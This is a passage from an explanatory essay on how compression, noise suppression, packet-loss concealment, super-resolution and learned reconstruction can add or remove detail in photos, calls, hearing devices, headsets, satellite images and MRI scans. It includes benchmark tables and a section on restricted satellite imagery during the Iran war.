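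The Xerox fault shows that a hallucination can occur without a trained model. No part of the process was learned, but a fixed rule put a plausible, false detail into a document. One advantage of the fixed rule was that once Kriesel had described the fault, engineers could identify the step that caused it and change that step.

Learned compression goes further than reusing patches from the same page. Ordinary JPEG, the format of most photographs on the internet, splits a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a mixture of wave patterns and stores the finer patterns only roughly. If it discards too much, the blocks become visible and viewers can tell that the picture is poor. JPEG AI, which became an international standard in 2025, instead uses one neural network to turn the picture into a compact set of numbers, which the software rounds and stores, and another to rebuild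 a picture from the rounded numbers.

This is the same kind of inverse problem that a scanner solves, but it starts from stored numbers instead of sensor readings. A smaller file generally leaves more possible images that fit those numbers. At low file sizes, a network trained for realism could therefore produce a readable number plate with the wrong number on it. An advantage of JPEG AI over phone software is that its decoding network is part of a published standard, so an outsider can test it.

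A person can receive such a file even if no one pressed an "enhance" button. The original pixels may no longer exist, because a phone or website that compresses a picture usually keeps only the compressed version.

### YouTube's changes to Shorts

In 2025 YouTube processed users' videos in this way without telling them. Creators of Shorts, its short vertical videos, complained that their clips looked odd, with smoothed skin and overly sharp folds in clothing. Rick Beato, a music YouTuber, thought his hair looked strange and he almost seemed to be wearing make-up. His friend Rhett Shull compared his own Shorts with the same clips on Instagram and found a clear difference. Shull mainly objected that viewers might think he had used AI to make his videos, and trust him less.

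In August, Rene Ritchie, who handles YouTube's relations with creators, confirmed that the company was running an experiment on some Shorts. He said it used traditional machine learning, with no generative AI or upscaling, to reduce blur and noise and improve clarity, much as a modern phone does when it records a video. YouTube later said it was working on a way for creators to opt out.

YouTube's model used traditional rather than generative AI, so it probably changed videos less than an image generator would have. But noise removal can smooth away the real texture of someone's skin even without generative AI.

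The comparison with phones is weaker because YouTube changed Beato's and Shull's videos after they had approved them. A phone's owner can check a clip right after recording it, while the scene is still in front of her, and record it again with another app if it looks wrong. Beato's and Shull's viewers had no way of knowing that the man on the screen looked slightly different from the one in the uploaded file, and Shull needed a second copy on another company's site to demonstrate it.

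## Live sound and video: calls, hearing devices and headsets

A phone call usually leaves no recording that somebody could later compare with another copy, as they could with a YouTube video. The processing also has to finish within a fraction of a second, or the two people start talking over each other.

### The steps of a voice call

A caller's microphone picks up her voice, the noise around her and the sound from her loudspeaker. Without echo removal, the person at the other end would hear his own words a moment later. Her device has a copy of the sound it sent to the loudspeaker, so the software estimates how the room changes that sound before it reaches the microphone and subtracts the result from the microphone signal. If both people talk at once, removing the last of the echo can also remove some of her voice.

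Noise suppression comes next. A typical learned model splits the sound into short slices and each slice into frequency bands, then multiplies each band by a number near 1 where speech dominates and near 0 where noise does. Engineers call this set of numbers a mask.

A codec then compresses the speech and splits it into packets, often of 20 milliseconds each, to send over the internet. To save data, it may send only the frequencies up to 8 kHz. In December 2025, Opus, a codec common in internet calls, gained an experimental option that uses a neural network at the receiving end to generate the missing frequencies from 8 to 20 kHz. Its developers consider this safe because the frequencies below 8 kHz already contain everything that distinguishes one speech sound from another. They did not try to extend old telephone sound, which stops at about 4 kHz, because the results tend to be unreliable.

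Some apps let the speaker turn off noise suppression, as Zoom does with its "original sound" setting. The listener can't undo it, because the speaker's device removes the noise before sending the audio. Silence in the background is therefore poor evidence that a caller is alone, since the software may have removed a second person's whisper that someone in the room would hear.

### Filters and generated speech

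A mask only turns down parts of what the microphone recorded, so most of its errors are missing sounds, such as a lost consonant. A generative model synthesises new speech to fit the noisy recording, so it can produce a clear word that nobody said.

*A Comparison of Generative and Discriminative Methods for Speech Enhancement* (Shetu, Habets and Brendel, 2026) explains the difference by how the models are trained. A discriminative model, the kind behind most masks, is trained to minimize error, while a generative model is trained to produce realistic speech. The same trade-off exists for pictures. Discriminative models are already common in consumer devices, but most generative models are very large, and many need to process the sound repeatedly. Ordinary calls today are therefore more likely to lose sounds than to gain false ones.

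In *PASE*, Rong, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how often the words change. The researchers, from Nanjing University and Cisco, which makes the Webex calling service, mixed 1,000 clips of audiobook readings with noise and added room echo to about half of them. At its loudest, the noise had about three times the power of the speech. A speech recogniser then transcribed each version, and a separate program predicted how listeners would rate the sound from 1 to 5. The word error rate is the number of words the recogniser got wrong, missed or added, as a share of the words spoken.

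| Version of the clips | Word error rate | Predicted quality |
|---|---|---|
| Clean original | 2.60% | 3.26 |
| Noisy, unprocessed | 14.35% | 1.44 |
| TF-GridNet (discriminative) | 9.93% | 2.62 |
| FlowSE (generative) | 30.13% | 1.74 |
| LLaSE-G1 (generative) | 36.58% | 3.17 |
| StoRM (generative) | 45.94% | 2.55 |
| Adobe Enhance Speech V2 (commercial) | 21.32% | 4.09 |
| PASE (generative) | 7.49% | 3.09 |

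Adobe's product, which is for recordings rather than live calls, scored higher on quality than the clean originals but raised the word error rate by about half. It also made the speakers sound less like themselves, according to a program that compares voices. Rong and colleagues call false words "linguistic hallucinations" and changes to the speaker's voice "acoustic hallucinations". An acoustic hallucination would matter in a dispute about who is speaking, even if every word were right.

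PASE, the researchers' own system, was the most accurate on words. Its main network had already learned from 94,000 hours of speech by filling in hidden stretches. In a test, the same network had an error rate of 38.62% without this training and 7.62% with it. Better prior knowledge of speech can therefore greatly reduce the number of false words.

Shetu and colleagues' results are more favourable to generative models in general. They trained all their models on the same kinds of noisy speech, whereas Rong and colleagues mostly used the released versions of rival models, which may not have suited the test. When the noise had roughly 2.5 to 5 times the power of the speech, six generative models cut the word error rate from 89% to between 39% and 62%. When the noise had up to twice the power of the speech, four of the six improved on the unprocessed 39%, and the other two made no difference.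 Above five times the power of the speech, where listeners can make out the least for themselves, the results became much worse, and the researchers found sounds in the output that were not in the original speech.

Word error rates have two weaknesses here. First, speech recognisers themselves invent words. In *HALAS* (2026), a collection of difficult audio in which people marked such errors, recognisers invented words in 21.4% to 43.8% of clips, depending on the recogniser. The differences between rows in the table are therefore more reliable than the rates themselves. Second, the rate counts a missing word and a false word as one error each, although a listener can often notice that a word is missing and ask about it.

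People are not much better at detecting false words. *Interspeech 2025 URGENT Speech Enhancement Challenge* (2025) reports that listeners preferred some generative systems to the best discriminative one. They rated the "overall quality" of each clip without hearing the original, so they had little reason to mark down a wrong word that sounded natural. *P.808 Multilingual Speech Enhancement Testing* (2025), on the same competition, warns that such ratings can be insensitive to hallucinations. A person on a call also hears only the processed version.

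A rhyme test is a better way to catch false consonants. The listener hears one word and chooses between two that differ in a single sound, such as "dense" and "tense". In *Benchmarking Neural Speech Codec Intelligibility with SITool*, Leschanowsky, Lakshminarayana and colleagues (2025) note that most evaluations of learned codecs focus on quality instead. In *A Comprehensive Listening Test Battery for ML Audio Codec Evaluation*, Lechler (2025) proposed adding a rhyme test to the trials of new codecs at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards. By June 2026 a working group there had adopted the proposal as a draft, Lechler and Wojcicki's *Test Battery for Opus ML Codec Extensions* (2026).

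### When packets go missing

Packets can arrive late or not at all, and the receiving device still has to play something. *Improving Audio Quality in Duo with WaveNetEQ* (Barrera and Stimberg, 2020) reported that 99% of calls on Duo, then Google's calling app, had network problems of this kind. A fifth of those calls lost more than 3% of their sound, and a tenth lost more than 8%.

Many calls lose only a little audio, according to *PLCMOS* (2023), but long gaps do occur. *INTERSPEECH 2022 Audio Deep Packet Loss Concealment Challenge* (2022) used patterns of loss from real Microsoft Teams calls and sorted them by their longest gap, from under 120 milliseconds up to one second. The organisers chose a mix of easy and hard cases, so the sample doesn't show how common each gap length is.

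The older way to repair a gap in the sound is a fixed rule that repeats the last vibration of the voice. A vowel is made of many similar vibrations, so this works well for gaps of up to 20 milliseconds, but at 60 milliseconds or more it sounds robotic. Even neural networks have difficulty with the end of a syllable. *Real Time Packet Loss Concealment with Mixed Generative and Predictive Model* explains that the simplest approach is to keep using the last available description of the sound. If the voice was fading when the gap began, that description is slightly out of date, and the repair can prolong a syllable that had ended.

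Google's WaveNetEQ uses a neural network on the receiving phone to fill gaps in speech with a synthetic version of the speaker's own voice. It generates slightly more sound than the gap needs so that it can fade from the synthetic voice into the real one. In a sample that MIT Technology Review described, it replaced the second syllable of "trouble". Barrera and Stimberg say that it can finish a syllable but does not predict words. The synthetic voice fades as the gap goes on and is silent after 120 milliseconds. Barrera and Stimberg found no significant difference in word errors between WaveNetEQ and the fixed rule.

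English speakers produce roughly four or five syllables a second, so a syllable usually lasts longer than 120 milliseconds. Suppose a caller says "I did not sign it" and the network drops the packets that carry "not". Google's model would leave a gap, and the listener could ask him to repeat the sentence. A model that smoothly joined "did" to "sign" would reverse his meaning, and the listener would hear nothing to suggest that a word was missing.

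Newer systems try to fill much longer gaps. *UniPASE* (Rong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends PASE to repair lost packets and tests the extended system on clips from a 2024 competition.

| Longest gap in the clip | Word error rate before repair | Word error rate after repair | Predicted quality after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 120 ms | 9.32% | 9.28% | 4.35 |
| 120 to 500 ms | 16.17% | 11.11% | 4.33 |
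| 500 ms to 1 second | 27.31% | 18.58% | 4.26 |
| 1 to 3 seconds | 32.81% | 28.31% | 4.13 |

The repair reduced errors at every length, partly because clips with one long gap also contain short ones that are easier to fill. Predicted quality hardly fell, even though more than a quarter of the words were wrong or missing in clips with gaps of more than a second. Those clips scored 4.13, compared with 4.22 for undamaged speech, which had an error rate of 8.25%. UniPASE works only on finished recordings, where it can use the speech on both sides of a gap, so a live system would have a harder task.

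Human ratings follow the same pattern. *The ICASSP 2024 Audio Deep Packet Loss Concealment Grand Challenge* (Diener, Branets and colleagues, 2024) reports that the competition's two joint winners raised listeners' overall ratings from 2.37 to 3.49 and 3.44. The repairs made the calls much more pleasant but no easier to understand, at least for a speech recogniser, whose word accuracy was 0.83 with the gaps left in and 0.81 and 0.84 after the winners' repairs.

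The language of the call matters too, because UniPASE's prior comes from English speech. The researchers reduced clean recordings to UniPASE's network's description of their speech sounds, then rebuilt them from that description alone. This added 0.13 percentage points to the character error rate in English and 6.05 in Chinese. The complete system also uses other information about the sound, so this test exaggerates the difference, but the system may still produce more false syllables in Chinese than in English.

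Another approach sends the receiver a description of recent speech, so that it has less to invent when packets are lost. Valin and Buethe (2026), in *Deep Audio Redundancy (DRED) Extension for the Opus Codec*, propose that each packet also carry a rough summary of the previous second or more, at about a fiftieth of the normal data rate. The summary starts as 20 numbers for every 10 milliseconds, which describe the balance of frequencies, the pitch and how strongly the voice is vibrating. If packets go missing, a neural network synthesises the lost speech from the summary in the next packet to arrive. The new waveform differs a lot from the original but sounds similar.

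Speech rebuilt from the summary is much better evidence of what somebody said than a continuation based only on earlier speech, because the summary comes from the missing words. The summary can still be too rough, and Opus's developers say their first version sometimes sounded slurred. Retraining it to avoid large errors made the speech easier to understand, although it did not sound any better.

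Concealment can leave the sound that arrived unchanged, an advantage over generative noise removal, which may replace the whole voice. One of the systems that *Self-Supervised Test-Time Tuning for Packet Loss Concealment* (2026) examines does this, using the model to fill only the gaps. The receiving device has to identify these gaps anyway, so a call recorder could save a list of them.

A listener usually can't turn off concealment, but she can ask the speaker to repeat an important sentence. The gaps are unlikely to fall on the same word twice. Repetition is a weaker check on noise suppression, because a model that removed a quiet consonant once will probably remove it again.

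### Hearing aids and earphones

Noise suppression in a hearing aid changes what the wearer hears of the room. Phonak's Audeo Sphere has a chip that runs a neural network with 4.5 million parameters. The network learned from 22 million sound samples to separate speech from noise, and it applies a mask to 64 frequencies, according to *Electromyographic responses of the auriculomotor system during effortful listening*. The version that study used also amplified the remaining speech. Phonak claims an improvement of up to 10 decibels in ideal conditions, which is a tenfold increase in the power of speech relative to noise.

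*Hearing Smarter*, a review of research on AI in hearing devices, finds that older noise reduction made listening more comfortable but did not help people recognise more words. Learned methods have improved word recognition in several studies, by about 46 to 65 percentage points in some of them. *DNN-Based Noise Reduction Significantly Improves Bimodal Benefit in Background Noise* tested people with a hearing aid in one ear and a cochlear implant, which stimulates the hearing nerve electrically, in the other. The hearing aid's average benefit in noise was 40% with a neural network and 21% with conventional processing. Some participants scored too close to the maximum for the test to measure their full improvement.

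For these wearers, the processed sound can be a more reliable guide than the unprocessed sound to what a person in front of them is saying. It is worse for anything the network treats as noise, which could include a bicycle behind the wearer or a quarrel at the next table. The usual tests do not measure this loss. *The Effect of Deep Neural Network Implementation on Speech Recognition* (Folkeard, Ashkanichenarlogh and colleagues, 2026) tested speech from the front and from the side, and measured recognition, effort and sound quality. A wearer could do well on all three measures and still not hear the bicycle. Several of the researchers work for Sonova, which owns Phonak.

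Earphones can also let the wearer choose what to hear. *Semantic Hearing* (Veluri, 2023) describes a prototype headset that blocks outside sound while a neural network picks out the kinds of sound the wearer has selected and plays them back. A walker could hear birds but not other hikers, or block traffic noise but let sirens and car horns through. The system preserves the cues that show which direction a sound comes from, and it worked in indoor and outdoor places not in its training data.

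The headset can block a sound that the wearer didn't think to select, or one that the network fails to recognise, such as an unusual horn. Her later statement that she heard a siren would be fairly good evidence that there was one, but her statement that she heard nobody shout would be very weak evidence that nobody did if she had selected only birdsong.

Someone with normal hearing can check the sound by taking the earphones out and listening again. A hearing-aid wearer can often choose a setting without the neural network, but that setting still processes the sound, and without the aid she may hear too little to compare the two. A companion with good hearing can do it for her.

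### Redrawn eyes and faces

The camera in a laptop or phone sits above or beside the picture of the other caller, so a person who looks at the screen appears to look away. Gaze correction redraws the eyes so that they seem to look into the camera. Apple's FaceTime has offered this for years in a feature called Eye Contact. The effect is small, but it removes evidence that people use in conversation, such as signs that someone is reading from notes or glancing at another person in the room.

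The caller can switch Eye Contact off, but the viewer can't and probably won't know whether it is on. This is a poor arrangement for a job interview or a court hearing by video, where the viewer has a reason to check. Anyone beside the caller can see where he is really looking.

Some systems redraw the whole face. The sender's device transmits one ordinary picture and then only the changing positions of points on the face and head. A neural network at the other end animates the picture to match. This needs far less data than video and works much like rebuilding speech from DRED's summaries. But the points describe movement, so they can leave out a blush, tears or a fresh bruise. The receiver can't recover the original video because the sender never transmitted it, so both sides have to switch to ordinary video to show these details.

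Apple's Vision Pro headset redraws the wearer's face during calls partly because it covers most of it. The wearer scans her face beforehand, and during a call the headset tracks her eyes and mouth to animate a likeness called a Persona. To show ordinary video of her uncovered face, she has to take the headset off or call from another device. Even someone in the room with her can't fully check the likeness, because the headset hides part of her face.

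### Seeing the room through a headset

Headsets such as the Vision Pro and Meta's Quest 3 block the wearer's direct view of the room. Cameras on the outside film the room, and screens in front of the eyes show the video. This is called passthrough. Because the cameras are not where the eyes are, software has to shift the picture to compensate, which can bend the edges of nearby objects.

*The Perceptual Cost of Passthrough* (2026) tested the eyesight of people wearing the Vision Pro, the Quest 3 and the older Quest Pro. Only the Vision Pro gave any participants normal contrast sensitivity, the ability to tell similar shades apart. The Quest Pro produced the most colour errors. In dim light, people saw finer detail with the Vision Pro than with the Quest 3. The devices' pixel counts did not predict how sharply people saw, so buyers can't judge sharpness from the specifications.

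Contrast sensitivity fell in dim light with both Quest headsets but was higher with the Vision Pro. The researchers suggest that Apple's image processing, which includes a low-light feature, preserves more usable detail. The extra detail helps a wearer find a dropped key, but the processing might also lead her to misjudge how dark the room was. That could matter if she later had to say whether another person could have seen the key.

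The study found mostly missing contrast and inaccurate colours rather than invented objects, although the same design would let software deliberately alter the wearer's view of the room. None of these headsets has an optical view, so the wearer sees only dark screens when the cameras are off. But she can lift the headset to see the room directly, and anyone standing next to her can see it without a headset.

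## Satellite images

Most people who doubt a satellite image of a bombed town cannot go there to look, so the best way for them to check it is often to compare it with another satellite image.

The processing of satellite images is easier to study than the processing of phone photos. For example, the European Union's Sentinel-2 satellites photograph most of the world's land about every five days. The EU releases the images for free and documents how its software produces them.

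### From the detector to the map

A Sentinel-2 satellite builds up an image line by line as its rows of detectors sweep over the ground. It records 13 ranges of wavelength, called bands. The red, green and blue bands and one infrared band have pixels 10 metres wide, and the other nine have pixels 20 or 60 metres wide.

Two detector cells can give slightly different readings for the same light. Engineers measure these differences by recording the dark ocean at night and a panel on the satellite that reflects a known share of sunlight. Software then corrects every reading, a step called calibration.

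Next, the software places the readings on a map. A mountain seen at an angle appears shifted sideways, so this step needs a model of the land's height. The readings rarely fall exactly on the squares of the map grid, so the software interpolates between them. It also converts brightness into reflectance, the share of sunlight that comes back:

ρ = πLd² / (E cos θ)

Here L is the measured brightness, E is the strength of sunlight in that band, d is the distance to the sun as a multiple of its average, and θ is the sun's angle from the vertical. This makes winter and summer pictures comparable.

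The last standard step removes the effect of the air, which scatters extra blue light towards the satellite and absorbs other wavelengths. The software estimates haze and water vapour by comparing bands, then uses a physical model of the atmosphere to calculate the ground's reflectance.

| Level | What the file holds | What the software has done |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1A | The detectors' readings | Packed or unpacked the data |
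| 1B | Brightness at the satellite, in the sensor's own geometry | Calibrated the readings |
| 1C | Reflectance above the atmosphere, on a map grid | Aligned the image to the map |
| 2A | Reflectance at the ground | Corrected for the atmosphere |

All of this processing is fixed, but it can still remove things that were really there. Software that subtracts haze may also subtract some of the smoke from a fire, so Level 1C is better for finding smoke than the more heavily corrected Level 2A. The viewing program then sets which bands are displayed and how bright they are.

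### Sixteen values from one reading

Learned super-resolution usually starts from one of the last two levels. A common goal is to turn 10-metre pixels into 2.5-metre ones. Each large pixel covers a four-by-four square of small ones, so the model has to produce 16 values from one reading in each band, or 64 values from 4 readings across the four 10-metre bands.

Suppose a pixel has a reflectance of 0.20. The ground it covers could have a reflectance of 0.20 throughout. It could also consist of sixteen equal squares, fifteen with a reflectance of 0.16 and one, perhaps a metal roof, with 0.80, because (15 × 0.16 + 0.80) / 16 is also 0.20. The bright square could be in any of the sixteen positions. The satellite measured only the average, so the model has to supply the arrangement.

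Neighbouring pixels hold a little information about where a bright object lies, because the telescope's blur spreads some light across pixel borders. But each neighbour also adds sixteen unknown values of its own. Neighbours mostly help the model guess. For example, if a road enters a pixel on one side and leaves on the other, it probably runs straight through.

Other bands help identify the material. Healthy plants reflect much more near infrared than bare soil, so the bands together can show that grass covers half of a pixel's area, but not which half.

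Repeat passes add real measurements, as small hand movements do for a phone camera. If the pixels fall 2.5 metres further east on the next pass, each one loses a column of four small squares and gains another, and the change in its reading shows how the two columns differ. Sixteen passes with suitable shifts would provide as many readings as there are unknown values, although noise and blur would still hide the finest detail. At one pass every five days, that takes at least 75 days of clear skies, and the ground has to stay the same throughout. The method therefore suits a harbour wall much better than a recently shelled building.

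Developers often test methods for sharpening satellite images on pictures they have shrunk themselves, because they can compare the result with the original. *Multitemporal and multispectral data fusion for super-resolution of Sentinel-2 images* (2023) warns that performance on real images may differ substantially. Developers can instead compare the result with a sharper picture from another satellite, but that picture was usually taken at a different time and in different light.

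### Damaged buildings and missing houses

Iagaru and colleagues tested which details can be determined from a Sentinel-2 image. They took 179 images at 2.5-metre resolution and used a fixed formula to calculate a 10-metre version of each. They then pasted details from elsewhere into the sharper images, keeping only the part of each change that lies in the formula's null space, meaning that it doesn't show up in the 10-metre version.

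In one example, buildings in good condition were replaced with buildings in bad condition. The altered picture still looked realistic, and reducing it to 10-metre resolution produced almost the same image as reducing the original. No software can therefore determine from the 10-metre image alone whether these buildings are intact.

In another example, they tried to remove a group of houses. This time, the part of the change that the sensor couldn't detect only blurred the houses, and the result hardly looked realistic. The houses had left a clear trace in the 10-metre image, so any method whose output fits the readings must show something similar there.

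The researchers also ran a diffusion model several times on altered scenes. Its pictures resembled the original scenes rather than the altered ones it was supposed to recover. For one scene, they set aside 4 of the 11 pictures because the details the model drew in the same place varied so much.

The researchers chose these few examples by hand, and the formula only approximates the real satellite. The examples don't show what share of damaged buildings super-resolution would get wrong. An image from an earlier pass, or a radar image, might also distinguish cases that a single picture can't. But one realistic pair is enough to show that the ambiguity exists, and the condition of a building is often what people want to know after an air strike.

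Iagaru and colleagues searched more than 160,000 satellite image patches, each 40 metres wide, and found farmland that could replace part of a forest in an image. A field would be unlikely in the middle of a forest, but the sensor data were not enough to rule one out.

### Counting invented and missing detail

A single accuracy score doesn't show whether the software invented a building or missed one. OpenSR-test, a benchmark for satellite super-resolution, scores these errors separately. *DiffFuSR* (2025) describes the benchmark's five sets of Sentinel-2 images, each with sharper reference pictures from other sources. One group of tests shrinks the sharpened image and checks that it still matches the original. Another measures hallucination (detail absent from the reference), omission (reference detail the method failed to recover) and improvement (correct added detail).

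Suppose a reference picture shows 10 houses and a model draws 12, of which 8 are real. The model has invented 4 houses and omitted 2. A plain enlargement that shows only a blur invents none and omits all 10. The benchmark compares pixel values instead of counting houses, but the same trade-off affects its scores.

*Beyond Pretty Pictures* (2025) used these measures to compare several methods. Bicubic enlargement had the lowest hallucination score because it adds no fine detail, but every learned method beat it on nearly all the other measures. Among the learned methods, Swin2SR, which works from one image, had the highest hallucination score, and HighResNet, which merges images from several passes, had the lowest. This would fit with the extra passes replacing some of the guessing with measurement.

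The hallucination score nevertheless poorly predicted how useful the images were for automatically labelling what each part of the ground shows, while the omission score predicted it much better. This is a good reason to accept some invented detail when mapping a whole city, since a slightly misplaced wall hardly changes the total built-up area. The hallucination score matters more to an investigator who wants to know whether one particular building was standing, because she can't average out errors over many buildings.

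### Clouds and other dates

Clouds cover more than half of the world's land at any given moment. Software usually starts by marking the cloudy pixels, and a mistake can remove a white roof or leave in a thin cloud. A common fixed rule is then to take the middle value of each pixel's clear readings over a period such as three months. Every value in the resulting picture comes from a real measurement, but neighbouring pixels can come from different weeks.

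A learned model can draw the ground hidden beneath cloud in a satellite image from a particular day. It typically uses earlier and later pictures, and sometimes radar, which passes through cloud. Radar measures how strongly the ground reflects radio waves, which depends on the ground's shape, roughness and moisture. It doesn't measure colour, so the model has to infer colour from the pictures taken on other dates and from its training examples.

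If soldiers burn a village under cloud, a model that fills in the hidden area from last week's picture may show the village intact. The image would be wrong for the date on its label, even though the houses were real and in the right place. Radar from that date might reveal the collapsed walls, if the model gives it enough weight. A map showing which pixels the software filled, and from which dates, would let an analyst ignore the filled pixels.

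Dates can matter a great deal in human-rights work. Human Rights Watch used satellite images from 23 October 2024 that showed large groups of people moving south on the Salah al-Din road in Gaza. In images from the next day, the road appeared empty, and Israeli military vehicles stood where a large camp of tents had been. An image combining the two days could have shown the tents and the vehicles side by side, or left out the people.

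### Summaries in place of pictures

Some users now work with numerical summaries of satellite data instead of the images. AlphaEarth Foundations, a model that Google DeepMind released in 2025, takes a year of readings from several satellites and other sources and summarises each 10-metre square of land as 64 numbers. By comparison, Sentinel-2 alone can pass over a square about 70 times a year and record up to 13 bands each time, for a total of more than 900 readings.

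People compare whole sets of 64 numbers, because the individual numbers have no simple meaning such as "green" or "wet". Each set forms an arrow of length 1, and multiplying two arrows number by number and adding up the results gives 1 if they point the same way and less if they don't. A low result for the same field in two successive years suggests that something there changed. A user can also mark some known maize fields and have a simple program find squares with similar numbers, which takes far less work than sorting through years of cloudy images.

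The satellites measured light and radar echoes, but the model keeps only some of the differences between places. Training favors those that help predict its many sources of data, so a rare event that matters to only a few people may leave little trace. A yearly summary also can't show the day a building fell, and a building that fell in late December may hardly affect that year's numbers. Nobody can spot an error by looking at the 64 numbers, as they might spot a six-fingered hand in a picture. An analyst who finds a suspicious change has to go back to the dated images to see what it was.

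### Who owns the sensors

Governments have relied on satellites to check one another since the Cold War. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from interfering with each other's means of verification, which included satellites. Each country had its own sensors and analysts, so neither had to trust the other's pictures. Countries without such satellites have to buy images or accept an ally's account.

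Processing satellite images with a trained model is a particular risk in treaty monitoring because the state under observation can control what is visible to the satellite. A government that wants to hide a missile site may make it look like a warehouse, and a model trained mostly on ordinary sites will tend to remove the remaining signs that it isn't one. Sharpening can also produce a false detail that looks like a launcher, although a government with its own satellite can take another picture before accusing anyone.

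Reporters and human-rights groups depend on a few satellite operators. Israel banned international journalists from entering Gaza independently (Pultarova, 2025, *Satellite Monitoring Project Reveals Scope of Gaza Destruction*), so satellite images became one of the main outside checks on the damage. Images were also key evidence after a strike severely damaged a girls' school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, in the first hours of the US-Israeli war with Iran. Iran says the strike killed 175 people. CBS News' *Satellite companies curb access to Mideast imagery* (2026) includes pictures from Planet Labs, a US company, that show destroyed buildings in what appears to be a military compound and a hole in the roof of another building. News organisations later reported that a US military investigation had found the United States responsible (GIJN, 2026, *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’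 Access to Images from the Iran War*).

By then new pictures had largely stopped coming. In early March Planet began delaying new images of the Gulf states and nearby conflict zones by four days. It soon lengthened the delay to two weeks and added all of Iran. The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war* reported that Planet's competitor Vantor also limited access, and that both companies said no government had ordered the restrictions. Vantor exempted journalists from delays, but it has never given them images of US or allied forces.

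In April Planet went further, this time at the US government's request. TheWrap's *Satellite Company Halts Distribution of Images That Help Press Cover Iran War* reported that it would withhold images of the region until the war ended, except for some released case by case. SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported in July that Planet had restored access, but limits were in force again by November. Those limits also covered Gaza and southern Lebanon, according to Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026).

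The US government says it is concerned that Iran could use the pictures to attack American troops. That is a serious reason to delay pictures of a base, since an image a few days old can be useless for aiming, but a weaker reason to withhold pictures of places without US forces. *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) summarises a New York Times video report that the limits include such places. According to the same report, images from early in the war had revealed more damage to American bases than the government had acknowledged. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, which works on space security, argued in *'It probably will start a precedent'* that the April decision seemed to affect "the American public's ability to understand what's happening" more than the battlefield.

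These restrictions made the pictures less independent as evidence, although they did not alter the images themselves. The US government was a party to the war, a major customer of both companies and, from April, the source of the request to withhold images. Case-by-case release can also mislead people, even if every picture is accurate, because somebody chooses which ones they see.

Access to images from publicly owned satellites was also restricted. In *EU Satellite Imagery Delayed Over Gaza and Parts of West Bank*, an analysis for the investigative group Bellingcat, Williams (2026) found that since 28 March the EU had released Sentinel images of these areas 24 hours late without announcing it. When Israeli forces demolished homes in Hebron in October, a picture taken on the 26th was not available for the western half of the city until the 27th. In July, after a US request, the EU had published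 an order to delay images of the Gulf of Oman. It withdrew the text two weeks later, but the delay continued. A spokesperson told Bellingcat that images of Gaza were delayed because of threats from the wider war, not because of events in Gaza. In November, after the analysis appeared, the European Commission confirmed that it had "restrictive measures" in place but would not say where, according to Digi24's *CE limitează accesul la imaginile din satelit*.

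A reporter can still check a story after a day's delay. Losing the sharper commercial images is worse. The obvious substitute is the free Sentinel-2 images, which makes it more tempting to sharpen them with learned super-resolution. A hole three metres across in a roof like the one in Minab would cover about 9% of a 10-metre pixel, so a model that sharpened the image could easily draw the roof undamaged.

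## Medical scans

A radiologist who doubts an image can often have the patient scanned again. But MRI time is expensive and X-rays carry a small risk, so hospitals want to take fewer measurements. They increasingly rely on learned reconstruction, which uses a trained model to produce an image from the reduced data.

### What an MRI scanner measures

An MRI scanner uses a strong magnet and radio pulses to make hydrogen nuclei in the body give off faint radio signals, and a coil near the body picks up their total. To locate the signals' sources, the scanner makes the magnetic field slightly stronger on one side of the body than on the other. Nuclei in a stronger field turn faster, so signals from different places fall out of step. At a given moment, nuclei in some stripes across the body add to the total, while those in the stripes between them subtract from it. Each reading therefore measures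 how well the pattern of strong and weak signals across the body matches stripes of one width and direction.

The number of stripes per centimetre is called the spatial frequency. Wide stripes carry the overall shapes and brightness of the image, and narrow ones carry edges and fine detail. The scanner stores its readings in a grid called k-space, with the widest stripes at the centre. If the grid is full, a fixed calculation called the inverse Fourier transform turns it into an image without any learned model.

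A row of four pixels with brightnesses a, b, c and d shows what happens if the grid is not full. The scanner's readings for this row come down to four numbers:

- a + b + c + d
- a − c
- b − d
- a − b + c − d

Together, the four readings determine all four pixels. Suppose the scanner skips the last one, which measures the narrowest stripes. The other three readings are 20, −4 and 0 for the row (4, 4, 8, 4), which has a bright spot in the third pixel, and also for (2, 6, 6, 6), which has a dark spot in the first. The skipped reading would have distinguished them, because it is 4 for the first row and −4 for the second.

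Scanners skip readings to save time. A common type of scan records a group of k-space lines after each pulse and then waits for the nuclei to recover. If it records 16 lines per pulse and sends a pulse every 3 seconds, recording a full grid of 320 lines takes a minute, and recording half of them takes 30 seconds.

Some faster scans don't skip any lines. *Insights into Accelerated MRI Protocols for Pediatric Brain Assessment in Emergency Cases* describes a method that collects every line after a single pulse, so a child's examination, with several kinds of image, takes one or two minutes. The method requires a longer readout after the pulse. Newer protocols spread the lines over several pulses and add learned reconstruction.

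### How a network supplies the rest

If the scanner measures only every second line, the basic calculation produces an image in which one half of the head overlaps the other. Parallel imaging, an older remedy, uses several coils around the body. Each coil picks up nearby tissue more strongly, so the overlap looks different in each coil's image, and software can use a fixed rule to separate the two halves. The coils provide real extra measurements, but the image gets noisier as the scanner skips more lines.

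A neural network can let an MRI scanner skip more measurements. *Multidisciplinary, Clinical Assessment of Accelerated Deep-Learning MRI Protocols* (Ruff, Hauser and colleagues, 2025) explains how this works in Deep Resolve Boost, software that Siemens Healthineers builds into its scanners. The software alternates between two steps a fixed number of times. In one, the network edits the image to look more like its training examples, more than 25,000 fully measured slices from volunteers. In the other, the software uses the physics of the scanner to adjust the edited image so that it better matches the readings.

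The second step stops the network from drifting away from what the scanner measured, but it can't correct anything in the skipped lines that the coils also left undetermined. For the four-pixel row, both answers are consistent with the measurements, so the choice between a bright spot and a dark one depends on the training slices. If the volunteers were mostly healthy, as volunteers tend to be, few of those slices would have contained a tumour or a surgical scar.

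Other products work on the finished image instead of k-space. *The current status of AI accelerated MRI techniques in clinical use* (Haller, 2025), a review by a group of radiologists, points out that these let a doctor view the image before and after enhancement. Tools built into the scanner can use more of the measured signal, but the doctor may not know whether the enhancement was on. The review also notes that makers of both kinds publish little about how their products work.

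### The 2020 fastMRI challenge

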